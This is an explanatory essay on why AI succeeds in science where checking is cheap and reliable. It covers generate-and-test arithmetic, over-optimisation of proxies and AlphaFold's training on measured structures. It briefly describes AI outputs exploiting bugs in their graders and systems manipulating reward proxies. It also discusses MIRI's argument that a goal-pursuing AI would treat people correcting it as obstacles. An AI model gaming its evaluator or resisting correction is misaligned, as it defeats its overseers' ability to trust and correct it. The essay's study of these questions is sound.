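# Cheap, Reliable Evaluators as a Precondition of AI's Scientific Successes

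## What an evaluator is, and why it matters to the debate about planning

In artificial intelligence, an evaluator is any procedure that takes a candidate answer and returns a score or a verdict. Examples include a program that checks whether a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules, a laboratory test of how tightly a drug binds to its target, and a panel of referees reading a manuscript. Evaluators vary widely in speed, price and trustworthiness, and AI has done best in science where they are fast, cheap and trustworthy. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on open-ended discovery, lists the areas of quickest progress as code, mathematics, algorithm design, theorem proving and simulation-heavy science. A computer can do much of the checking in all of these areas.

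This pattern is relevant to an AI risk dispute over whether a machine can be extremely good at thinking without also planning toward outcomes in the world.

### The claim about planning, and the reply to its counterexamples

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, expects AI smarter than people to pursue goals. It argues in *The Problem* that solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". MIRI calls a system's behavior goal-oriented if the system keeps changing the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish meets this definition within chess, because it changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them and keeps playing to win. MIRI's main reason for linking long-term problem-solving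 to goals is that a long project in a large and untidy world keeps running into obstacles nobody foresaw, so a system that completes such projects must be good at getting around obstacles and disposed to keep going.

*Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* applies the same reasoning to research. It argues that an AI capable of hard, novel science will be "approximately consequentialist", meaning that it will choose actions by predicting their consequences. (The term doesn't refer to the ethical theory.) If that is right, any AI that can do such science will also pursue goals, and one with the wrong goals would treat people who try to correct it as obstacles.

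Critics doubt the premise. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* examines the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put their case to the public. According to the article, the book assumes throughout, with little defense, that there is no near-term way to build an AI smarter than humans without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. Critics usually cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence within seconds. It solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology without pursuing any goals. FunSearch, which writes programs that solve mathematical problems, and GNoME, which proposes new crystals, seem to be further examples.

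In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They hold that an AI can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. Their proposal is a research plan, so it shows what some leading researchers think is possible but doesn't demonstrate that a machine can do it.

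The reply to the counterexamples is that AlphaFold and the rest succeeded because people had already supplied a cheap and reliable evaluator, such as a database of measured structures, a simulator, a program that grades programs or a proof checker. Given a score, a system only has to learn what scores well, or produce candidates and keep the best. Much research has no such score. Someone has to decide what to try, what would count as success and which experiment would settle the question. That work looks much more like planning, so the successes may not carry over to such research.

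This reply combines a claim about history with an inference. Anyone can check the history system by system. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) of AI systems that do research, broadly supports it, since the clearest successes they found pair a generator with an automatic evaluator. However, they were looking for results that outsiders could audit, which favours such cases. The inference is less certain, because a system may have relied on an evaluator only because one was available, and might have managed without it.

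Both the objection and the reply predate most of these systems. In a written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He said that some outer framework would have to direct the search, but that a non-agentic superhuman prover of formal theorems was plausibly much easier to build than an agentic one. He thought science was a harder case. Ngo guessed that this was because people must understand and judge a scientific answer, whereas a machine can check a proof, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor. He added that a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and often has to design experiments. He counted designing an experiment as planning, because it means searching for a set-up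 whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses.

### Generators, evaluators and agents

The generator is the part of a system that produces candidate answers. It may be a neural network that gives one answer per question, a language model that writes thousands of programs, or a person.

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, sets out the relation between candidates and checking formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a set of problems and $\mathcal{Y}$ a set of candidate solutions, and let $\mathcal{R} \subseteq \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y}$ contain exactly those pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ really solves $x$. The generator's job is to find, for a given $x$, some $y$ with $(x,y) \in \mathcal{R}$. In a verifiable domain there is also a procedure

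$$\text{Verify}: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \to \{0,1\}$$

that always finishes and returns 1 if and only if $y$ solves $x$. Many scientific evaluators return a number instead of a yes or no, which amounts to replacing $\{0,1\}$ with the real line.

The notation is useful because it separates $\mathcal{R}$ from Verify. Whether a drug cures a disease doesn't depend on what anyone can measure, but somebody has to build the evaluator, and it may fit the facts badly. A proxy is a score that stands in for the quality people want but can differ from it. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls.

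A system is agentic to the extent that it chooses actions by their predicted consequences, in pursuit of a goal, over many steps. These actions include ones taken only to gain information. A non-agentic system maps an input to an output, or proposes candidates for a fixed score, without choosing actions in the world toward a goal. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and its "affordances", meaning the range of things it can do. A person with complete paralysis, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances.

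Search is hard to place in this debate. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is clearly planning, and Yudkowsky described hard problems in general as searches for an input whose result, once known, gets a high score. A program that tries a million arrangements of shapes and keeps the tightest also fits that description. But it gets each result from a calculation it can repeat at will, and nothing is lost when a try fails. A scientist running a laboratory gets results from the world, where each try uses up resources and may change what is possible next. The dispute about planning concerns problems like the scientist's, and an evaluator that runs on a computer turns them into easier problems like the program's.

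### Training signal, search signal, final check

An evaluator can enter the work while a model learns, while a system looks for an answer, or after it has found one.

When an evaluator is used as a training signal, its scores are used to adjust the model itself. *RLVE* (2025), a project that trains language models on automatically generated puzzles, includes a program that generates a list of numbers, prompts the model to sort it, checks the output and returns a numerical reward. Training then shifts the model toward outputs that receive higher rewards. For Sudoku, the program checks the grid against the rules rather than against a stored solution, so it can reward any correct grid, including ones the programmers never thought of. The model keeps the skill after training, even if the evaluator is removed.

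A search signal selects among candidate solutions to one particular problem without changing the model. Suppose the task is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. A system proposes an arrangement, a short program measures the outer hexagon, and the system keeps the better arrangements and varies them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs in this way, has worked on problems of this type. It doesn't matter if the method works only for eleven hexagons, because the goal is to solve that one problem.

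The final check happens once, after the answer is produced. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, checks a finished proof regardless of how its author found it. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, treats this as the ideal case because a false proof of the theorem, as formally stated, cannot pass. Often a person does the final check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the worry that AI can now produce candidate results faster than experts can read them.

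The same evaluator can do all three jobs, as Lean does in some theorem-proving systems, but each job has different requirements. Training and search may call on an evaluator millions of times, so it has to be fast and cheap. They also make its errors matter more, because a generator that improves against a score will find outputs the score wrongly rewards as well as good ones. A final check can take a year. A clinical trial, for example, can decide whether one drug works, but nobody could run a million trials to train a network. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robots, similarly argues that the source of a judgment determines what each check costs, how often a system can ask for one, and how much the answer proves.

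Because of this distinction, "relying on" an evaluator also means different things for different systems. AlphaEvolve requires one for every problem it is used on. Researchers trained AlphaFold on measured structures and then evaluated it in a blind test, but biologists can use it to predict a new structure without an outside evaluator.

### What makes an evaluator good

Three people who have built such systems have published lists of what a problem needs if AI is to make headway on it.

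Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, named three criteria for problems suited to AI in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024): a massive combinatorial search space; a clear objective function, meaning a quantity to maximise or minimise; and plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. An average protein could in principle fold in roughly $10^{300}$ ways, far too many to try one by one. A model that has learned from data which shapes are plausible narrows the possibilities, and the objective guides the search through the rest. The objective in a game is to win, and for a natural system, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) gives the example of minimising free energy.

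The best-known of the lists is in the AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Wei starts by noting that checking an answer can be much easier or harder than finding one. A Sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking is sometimes harder. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that diet is good for people would take years. People can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a program in advance.

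Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- speed: checking a solution takes seconds
- scalability: many checks can run at once
- low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely
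- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions, and not merely pass or fail them

The last is easy to underrate. Checking a password guess is instant, objective and free of noise, but a wrong guess doesn't show which guesses are closer, so a system can't learn to guess better.

The law is an empirical generalisation, not a theorem. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. It is good evidence that AI solves tasks people can measure, but much weaker evidence that it fails at others. It is also unknown whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question. Wei's phrase "possible to solve" implicitly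 excludes any problems that can't be.

There is a proof for part of the list. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that where people disagree about the right answer, no evaluator that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate, because any verdict will contradict somebody's judgment.

There is also evidence that better checking stops helping at some point. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026), a language model proposed decision rules for scheduling jobs and for distributing computing work among vehicles. An automatic screen threw out bad proposals, and a fixed scoring function then measured the chosen rule on fresh data. Across 100 paired comparisons in each domain, stricter screening did not produce better rules. A later analysis suggested that the mix of proposals mattered, which is consistent with the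 fact that an evaluator can only choose among what the generator offers. The experiment provides little evidence about research with no evaluator, because it used the same final score throughout.

In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy draws much the same conclusion from the history of computing. He argues that older software automated whatever a programmer could specify step by step, while AI automates whatever somebody can verify, because verification lets a model practise. To allow practice, a task must be resettable (a new attempt can start from scratch), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one).

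All three lists require an automatic score that measures how good an attempt is, and attempts that take few enough resources to make in huge numbers. Hassabis's objective function, Wei's objective truth and Karpathy's rewardability are nearly the same requirement. The lists differ in smaller ways. Hassabis accepts a large stock of past measurements in place of a live evaluator, which is how AlphaFold learned. Wei is the most explicit about noise, and therefore about proxies. Only Karpathy mentions resetting, which is easy in a simulator but impossible with a patient or an ecosystem.

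None of the lists covers the choice of problem. Hassabis calls asking the right question "the hardest part of science" and says that AI systems cannot yet do it as well as human experts. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which builds on Karpathy's idea, models the human effort that AI-assisted work still requires. It finds that even with perfect checking, people must still specify what they want, and that this takes more effort when more of the task is new.

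Problems can fall short of these conditions in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Beyond Fixed Representations* distinguishes cases where the criterion of success is clear but slow or expensive to observe from cases where no current test can measure the value of a new idea. A clinical trial is a slow evaluator, but everyone knows what it would mean for the drug to work. When a field has no agreed standard for telling a good answer from a bad one, it lacks an evaluator, and more money or faster laboratories will not by themselves provide one.

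For tasks without a usable evaluator, Karpathy thinks the only options left are to imitate people or to hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will generalise. The second option matters to the argument about planning because, if training on proofs and programs also makes a model good at judging open questions, the lack of an evaluator in some field is a much smaller barrier than the reply to AlphaFold implies.

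## How cheap and how reliable a score must be: the arithmetic of generating and testing

Suppose a maze has seventeen forks in a row, with two branches at each fork and only one route to the exit. A planner with a map can get out on the first attempt, while someone who tosses a coin at every fork has one chance in 131,072. But if a computer can make an attempt in a microsecond and can tell when it has reached the exit, it can get out by random guessing in a fraction of a second, without a map. Repeated guessing with a test for success can therefore replace planning, to an extent that depends on how much time and computing each test takes and how often it gives the wrong answer.

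### What a hit costs

Let $p$ be the chance that any one candidate from the generator is good. If the candidates are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Researchers call this "coverage". If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, close to the coin-tosser's odds, a thousand tries have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, 100,000 tries about 63%, and 300,000 tries about 95%. The first success takes $1/p$ = 100,000 tries on average, so if each candidate costs $c$ to produce and test, the average cost of a success is $c/p$.

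If one candidate in 100,000 succeeds, finding a hit costs about $1,000 at one cent a test and about $100 million at $1,000 a test, even with the same generator. Running 100,000 week-long tests one after another would take a laboratory about 1,900 years.

The ratio $c/p$ also lets us calculate how much foresight is worth. Suppose an expert's judgement raises $p$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. That divides the cost of a hit by 1,000, just as dividing the cost of a test by 1,000 would. The expert saves $999 per hit if a test costs a cent, and nearly $100 million if it costs $1,000. Foresight and cheap testing are therefore substitutes, and a field with very cheap tests needs foresight much less.

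A score that gives partial credit shortens the search even more. If a bell rings after every correct turn, the coin-tosser can settle the seventeen forks one at a time and needs at most 34 turns. Each fork then adds at most two turns instead of doubling the number of possible routes. This is why continuous reward is on Wei's list, and why AlphaEvolve can build on its better attempts. Partial credit stops working when the path to a good answer runs through bad ones. For example, a bell that rang whenever the coin-tosser's straight-line distance to the exit shrank would be useless in a maze whose route first leads away from the exit.

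The formula for coverage assumes that every problem is equally hard, so it overstates how much repeated tries help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. A small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves the average problem 27% of the time. If every problem were that hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, since different models tend to fail on the same problems. Of 500 software-repair tasks in one set, 26 had not been solved by any of 175 AI systems.

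When $p$ is close to zero, even a free test is of little use. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 mathematical problems, mostly unsolved, and provides a program for each that quickly checks a proposed answer. Most leading models scored under 10%, although GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results. A cheap evaluator is therefore useful only if the generator can produce a good answer within an affordable number of tries.

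### How rare false positives have to be

So far the test has been perfect. Now let $\tau$ be the share of good candidates that the evaluator accepts, and let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the share of bad candidates that it accepts. The share of accepted candidates that are good is then

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is still 1 in 100,000, a million candidates include ten good ones, and an evaluator that never misses a good candidate accepts all ten. If its false-positive rate $f$ is 1 in 1,000, it correctly rejects 99.9% of the bad candidates but still accepts about 1,000 of them, so only about 1% of what it accepts is good. If $f$ is 1 in a million, it accepts about one bad candidate, so about 91% of what it accepts is good. For most accepted candidates to be good, $f$ has to be smaller than $p$.

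An evaluator this poor can still be very useful if a better one tests the candidates it passes. Suppose that the 1-in-1,000 evaluator costs a cent per test and that a completely reliable test costs $1,000. Screening 100,000 candidates costs $1,000 and leaves about 101, of which about 99% are wrong. Testing those 101 reliably costs another $101,000. The total is $102,000 per hit, about a thousandth of the $100 million it would cost to run the reliable test on every candidate.

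The survivors still need that second test, which is often an expert's review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tries to shorten the shortlist by splitting the checking of a mathematical solution between two models. One looks for possible errors, and the other judges whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Compared with taking votes among a model's overall verdicts, this sent reviewers 46% fewer invalid solutions on average, and 57% fewer after further training, without discarding more of the valid ones. That would save experts a lot of reading, but it only about halves the false positives, whereas going from 1% to 91% in the example above took a thousandfold cut.

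Missed hits usually do less harm, because an evaluator that rejects half of the good candidates only doubles the number of tries needed for a hit. They matter more when few tries are available. In one of Iyengar's tests, an AI agent had a single attempt at each software repair, and a language model then screened its work. The screening lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

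### Why more tries and more judges may not help

It is tempting to think that enough computing power can make up for a mediocre evaluator. Iyengar derives an exact formula that shows why it can't. Suppose a system generates $N$ candidates and submits one at random from those the evaluator accepts. Its chance of submitting a good one is

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad a=\tau p,\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p).$$

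Here $a$ is the chance that a candidate is both good and accepted, and $s$ is the chance that the evaluator accepts it at all. The part in brackets is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The ratio $a/s$ is the share of accepted candidates that are good, and it doesn't depend on $N$. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000 and $f$ at 1 in 1,000, the evaluator accepts its first candidate after about 1,000 tries, while the first good one takes about 100,000 tries to appear. As $N$ grows, the chance of success levels off at 1%.

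Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write short programs, used the standard tests of two programming benchmarks as the evaluator, and then ran much more thorough tests to find which programs really worked. Among the programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often, so some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When they included a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. The models are now old, but the ceiling comes from the arithmetic, so it applies to new ones too.

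Iyengar reports that when a model's program is wrong, the chance that it passes the standard tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the previous finding. Weak models write so many wrong programs that these make up a larger share of the programs that pass, even though a strong model's mistakes are subtler and each is more likely to pass. In science too, an evaluator that is good enough for one generator may not be good enough for its successor.

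Another remedy is to check twice, preferably with two unrelated kinds of measurement, because a second check helps only if it can catch what the first one misses. If two tests each have a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and their errors are independent, a bad candidate passes both only once in a million. In the earlier example, that raises the share of passing candidates that are good from 1% to 91%. But similar evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and left overall success almost unchanged. On graduate-level science questions, the same step helped by up to 4.8 percentage points.

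Repeated sampling often produces a right answer that selection methods fail to identify. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that, on two sets of mathematics problems without an automatic checker, at least one sample was correct for nearly 100% of problems, but every method of choosing among the samples stopped improving before the hundredth sample. Iyengar reports that one model's samples included a correct answer for 98% of problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

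### Choosing the highest score

When an evaluator returns a number, such as a binding strength or a predicted energy, the natural strategy is best-of-$N$ selection, which means generating $N$ candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. The quality of the chosen candidate depends on how closely the score tracks true quality.

Suppose that quality and score both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the correlation between them is $r$. A candidate that scores $s$ then has an expected quality of $rs$. If $r$ is 0.5, for example, half of a high score is on average luck. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen candidate has an expected score of $m_N$, so its expected quality is

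$$r\,m_N.$$

But $m_N$ grows very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen candidate, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates | Perfect score ($r=1$) | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 0.49 |

Choosing from 100 candidates with a perfect score gives a slightly better result (about 2.5) than choosing from a million with a score correlated at 0.5 (about 2.4). At a correlation of 0.1, choosing from a million gives a worse result than choosing from two with a perfect score (0.56).

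A correlation of 0.5 is a realistic figure. *UniScale* (2026) measured 0.51 between an evaluator's scores and the correctness of 105,840 answers from language models. (Correctness there was simply yes or no, so the bell-curve calculation fits only roughly.)

Drug discovery may be the most expensive example of this arithmetic. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) ask why the cost of developing each new drug, after inflation, rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 despite faster chemistry and cheaper testing. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and automated screening later made testing them about ten times cheaper. In their model, which also assumes normal distributions, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients can outweigh a tenfold or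 even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. The best-of-$N$ formula gives a similar result. If $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a search that used 1,000 candidates needs more than twenty times as many to do equally well, and a search that used a million needs about a thousand times as many.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the tests got worse on average. When an animal or laboratory model of a disease predicts well, it leads to good treatments, and researchers then move on to diseases whose models predict badly. This hypothesis would explain how the drug industry could get far better at generating and testing candidates and still find fewer drugs for its money, though few of the correlations it depends on have been measured directly.

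### Over-optimisation

In the bell-curve calculation, more candidates always help at least a little. Real proxies can perform worse, because the highest-scoring candidates may be the ones whose scores are wrong.

The standard measurement of this effect comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Since human judgements are expensive, they let one large reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for people, and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. A language model then wrote $n$ answers to a prompt, the proxy picked its favourite, and the gold model scored the choice. As $n$ grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. The curve was

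$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

$R$ is the gain in the gold score over an answer picked at random. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the generator's normal output. It is zero when $n=1$ and grows with the logarithm of $n$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the gold score improves at first and how quickly that improvement wears off. The gain is largest at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$.

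With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. At $d=4$, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random.

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at $n$ = 60,000. They attribute the curve's downturn mainly to candidates unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Ordinary random noise in the proxy could not explain the downturn, because it would only make the gains smaller than the proxy's scores suggest. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more selection before true quality began to fall.

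These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and the researchers warned that the curve might not hold for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. The constants also have to be measured again for each proxy. The same problem arises when the score is used as a training signal. Gao and colleagues found a similar curve for reinforcement learning, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this version also fits newer methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Evolved programs that exploit bugs in their graders are another case of over-optimisation.

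Recent work explains the downturn more exactly for problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that right answers have the higher average score but that the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. In a small sample the averages matter most, and a right answer usually wins. In a large sample the extremes matter most, and the wide spread of the wrong answers eventually puts one of them on top. If both sets of scores are normal, the turning point depends on a single ratio $g$, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the gap between the two standard deviations. It comes at about

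$$n^\star=e^{g^2/2}.$$

Selection starts to do harm after about 90 candidates at $g=3$, but only after about 270,000 at $g=5$, so a modest improvement in the evaluator can make a much larger search safe. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores. Under these conditions, accuracy rises and then falls as candidates are added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this rise and fall on school-level word problems.

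One remedy is more cautious selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) discusses a method that penalizes candidates the generator would rarely produce, since a learned score is most likely to be wrong about those. This suits a chatbot better than a discovery system, because an important new result is likely to be something the generator rarely produces, and the penalty may discard it. A proof checker needs no such penalty, because unusual proofs are as easy to check as familiar ones.

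### Searching with no insight at all

If the evaluator is fast and never wrong, the generator in theory needs no insight. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that uses no knowledge of the problem, yet is in one precise sense as good as the best possible method.

Levin's universal search runs every possible computer program side by side. It gives each program a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of the program's length, so short programs get the most. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first one that is right. Somewhere on the list is $A$, the best program for the problem. If $A$ is $\ell(A)$ bits long, it gets about one part in $2^{\ell(A)}$ of the time. So if $A$ alone would take time $T_A$, the universal search takes at most

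$$T_U\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A,$$

in the form given by Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. The factor $2^{\ell(A)}$ depends on how long the best program is and doesn't grow with the size of the problem. This is why computer scientists call the method optimal "up to a constant factor". The guarantee depends on the evaluator, since the search, as *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out, assumes a fast way of verifying what it finds.

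The constant factor makes the method useless in practice. For a program of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters or a couple of lines of code, it is $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. Later theorists reduced the factor almost to 1, but only by adding a fixed delay that *The New AI* concedes "may be huge" as well.

A recent result shows how far such guarantees can be from practice. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ switches can each be set to true or false so that a list of constraints is satisfied. Checking one setting is quick, but there are $2^n$ of them, and most computer scientists believed that any method would need time that grows exponentially with $n$. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved this. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. But Szeider,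 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ switches and constraints, which is more than any computer could store.

Learning closes the gap. Achille and Soatto prove that the most a universal solver can gain from past data depends on how much information the data share with the solution. Each shared bit can halve the search. The theorem covers only problems with a known evaluator. They add that a system with unlimited computing power could solve any checkable problem by brute force without learning anything.

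We can measure in bits how much of the narrowing down the generator and the evaluator each do. A generator that writes the right 1,000-bit program once in 100,000 tries has about 17 bits left to find, like the seventeen forks in the maze. Its training has supplied the other 983. The search and the evaluator can supply the last 17 only if the system can run 100,000 tests and false positives are rarer than hits. Systems like FunSearch would fail without their evaluators, but most of the narrowing down comes from what the generator has learned. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a generator that good has to plan.

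## Measured databases and simulators: protein structure, weather and materials

AlphaFold makes only a few predictions per protein rather than testing thousands of candidates against nature, so it has to rule out nearly all the wrong structures using what it learned in training. DeepMind could train it because biologists had spent half a century measuring protein shapes. Weather models learn from a comparable record of past weather. GNoME, which looks for new crystals, scores candidates with a physics calculation that a computer can run on demand.

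### How AlphaFold 2 learned from measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and its function depends on the shape it folds into. Finding that shape in the laboratory takes months or years. AlphaFold 2, the version that solved the problem in 2020, uses the sequence of residues to predict the position of every atom except hydrogen.

AlphaFold also takes in the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so residues that change together across species are probably neighbours. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network uses these patterns to build a table of relations between every pair of residues. The network adjusts the table so that the distances fit a single three-dimensional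 shape, places the residues in space, and then feeds the result back through itself several times to refine it. Predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

The network refines a structure without receiving an outside score or acting in the world, though the process can look like search. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the structure through nearly all of its layers before reaching a good one.

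In training, the score came from measured structures. The main part of the training signal is an average distance between predicted and measured atoms:

$$L=\frac{1}{KI}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\min\bigl(\lVert x_{ik}-x^{*}_{ik}\rVert,\;c\bigr).$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the predicted position of atom $i$ in residue $k$'s frame of reference, and $x^{*}_{ik}$ is its measured position in the same residue's frame. The cap $c$ keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the score. The formula gives partial credit for every atom that is nearly right. Because the formula compares each atom with its true position, the training program can also calculate which way the atom should move, which it could not learn from the score alone.

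The measurements come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. It now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, and *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research* estimates that about 60,000 structural biologists produced them. It held about 170,000 when Hassabis and his colleagues used it as their starting point for AlphaFold. The archive's American data centre, in RCSB PDB's *Impact*, assumes that redoing one structure would cost $100,000 on average. At that rough average, replacing today's archive would cost about $26 billion. Training AlphaFold itself took about eleven days on 128 processor cores.

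Training to convergence took about ten million samples. Making a new measurement for each one, at $100,000 apiece, would have cost about a trillion dollars. A database avoids this cost because a measured structure can serve as an evaluator any number of times.

Jumper and colleagues also supplemented the measured structures with predicted ones. They used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins from a sequence database and kept the predictions it was most confident in. They then trained a new network on a mixture in which three out of four samples came from these predictions, which were treated as correct answers. The new network was considerably more accurate.

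AlphaFold is trained to predict both a protein's structure and the accuracy of that prediction. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the local structure will agree with a measurement. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the score had a correlation of 0.76 with true accuracy. AlphaFold uses the score to choose among the outputs of five separately trained networks, and biologists use it to decide which parts of a prediction to trust.

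AlphaFold can also score other programs' predictions. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports that, when given candidate structures from other systems without the related sequences, AlphaFold ranked them better than any of the specialised ranking methods in a 2020 contest. AlphaFold needed an outside evaluator to learn from, but it can now evaluate structures itself. This weakens the inference that a system can only work where people have supplied a score, since a good enough stock of past measurements can teach a system to score new cases. The learned score is still a proxy, and is most trustworthy for proteins like those in the archive.

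### The blind test

The final check on AlphaFold had to be external, because a system's confidence in its own answers can't establish that they are right. It came from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. Experimenters who have solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence before publishing the structure. Competitors submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. Competitors can't win by memorising the database, because it doesn't yet contain those structures.

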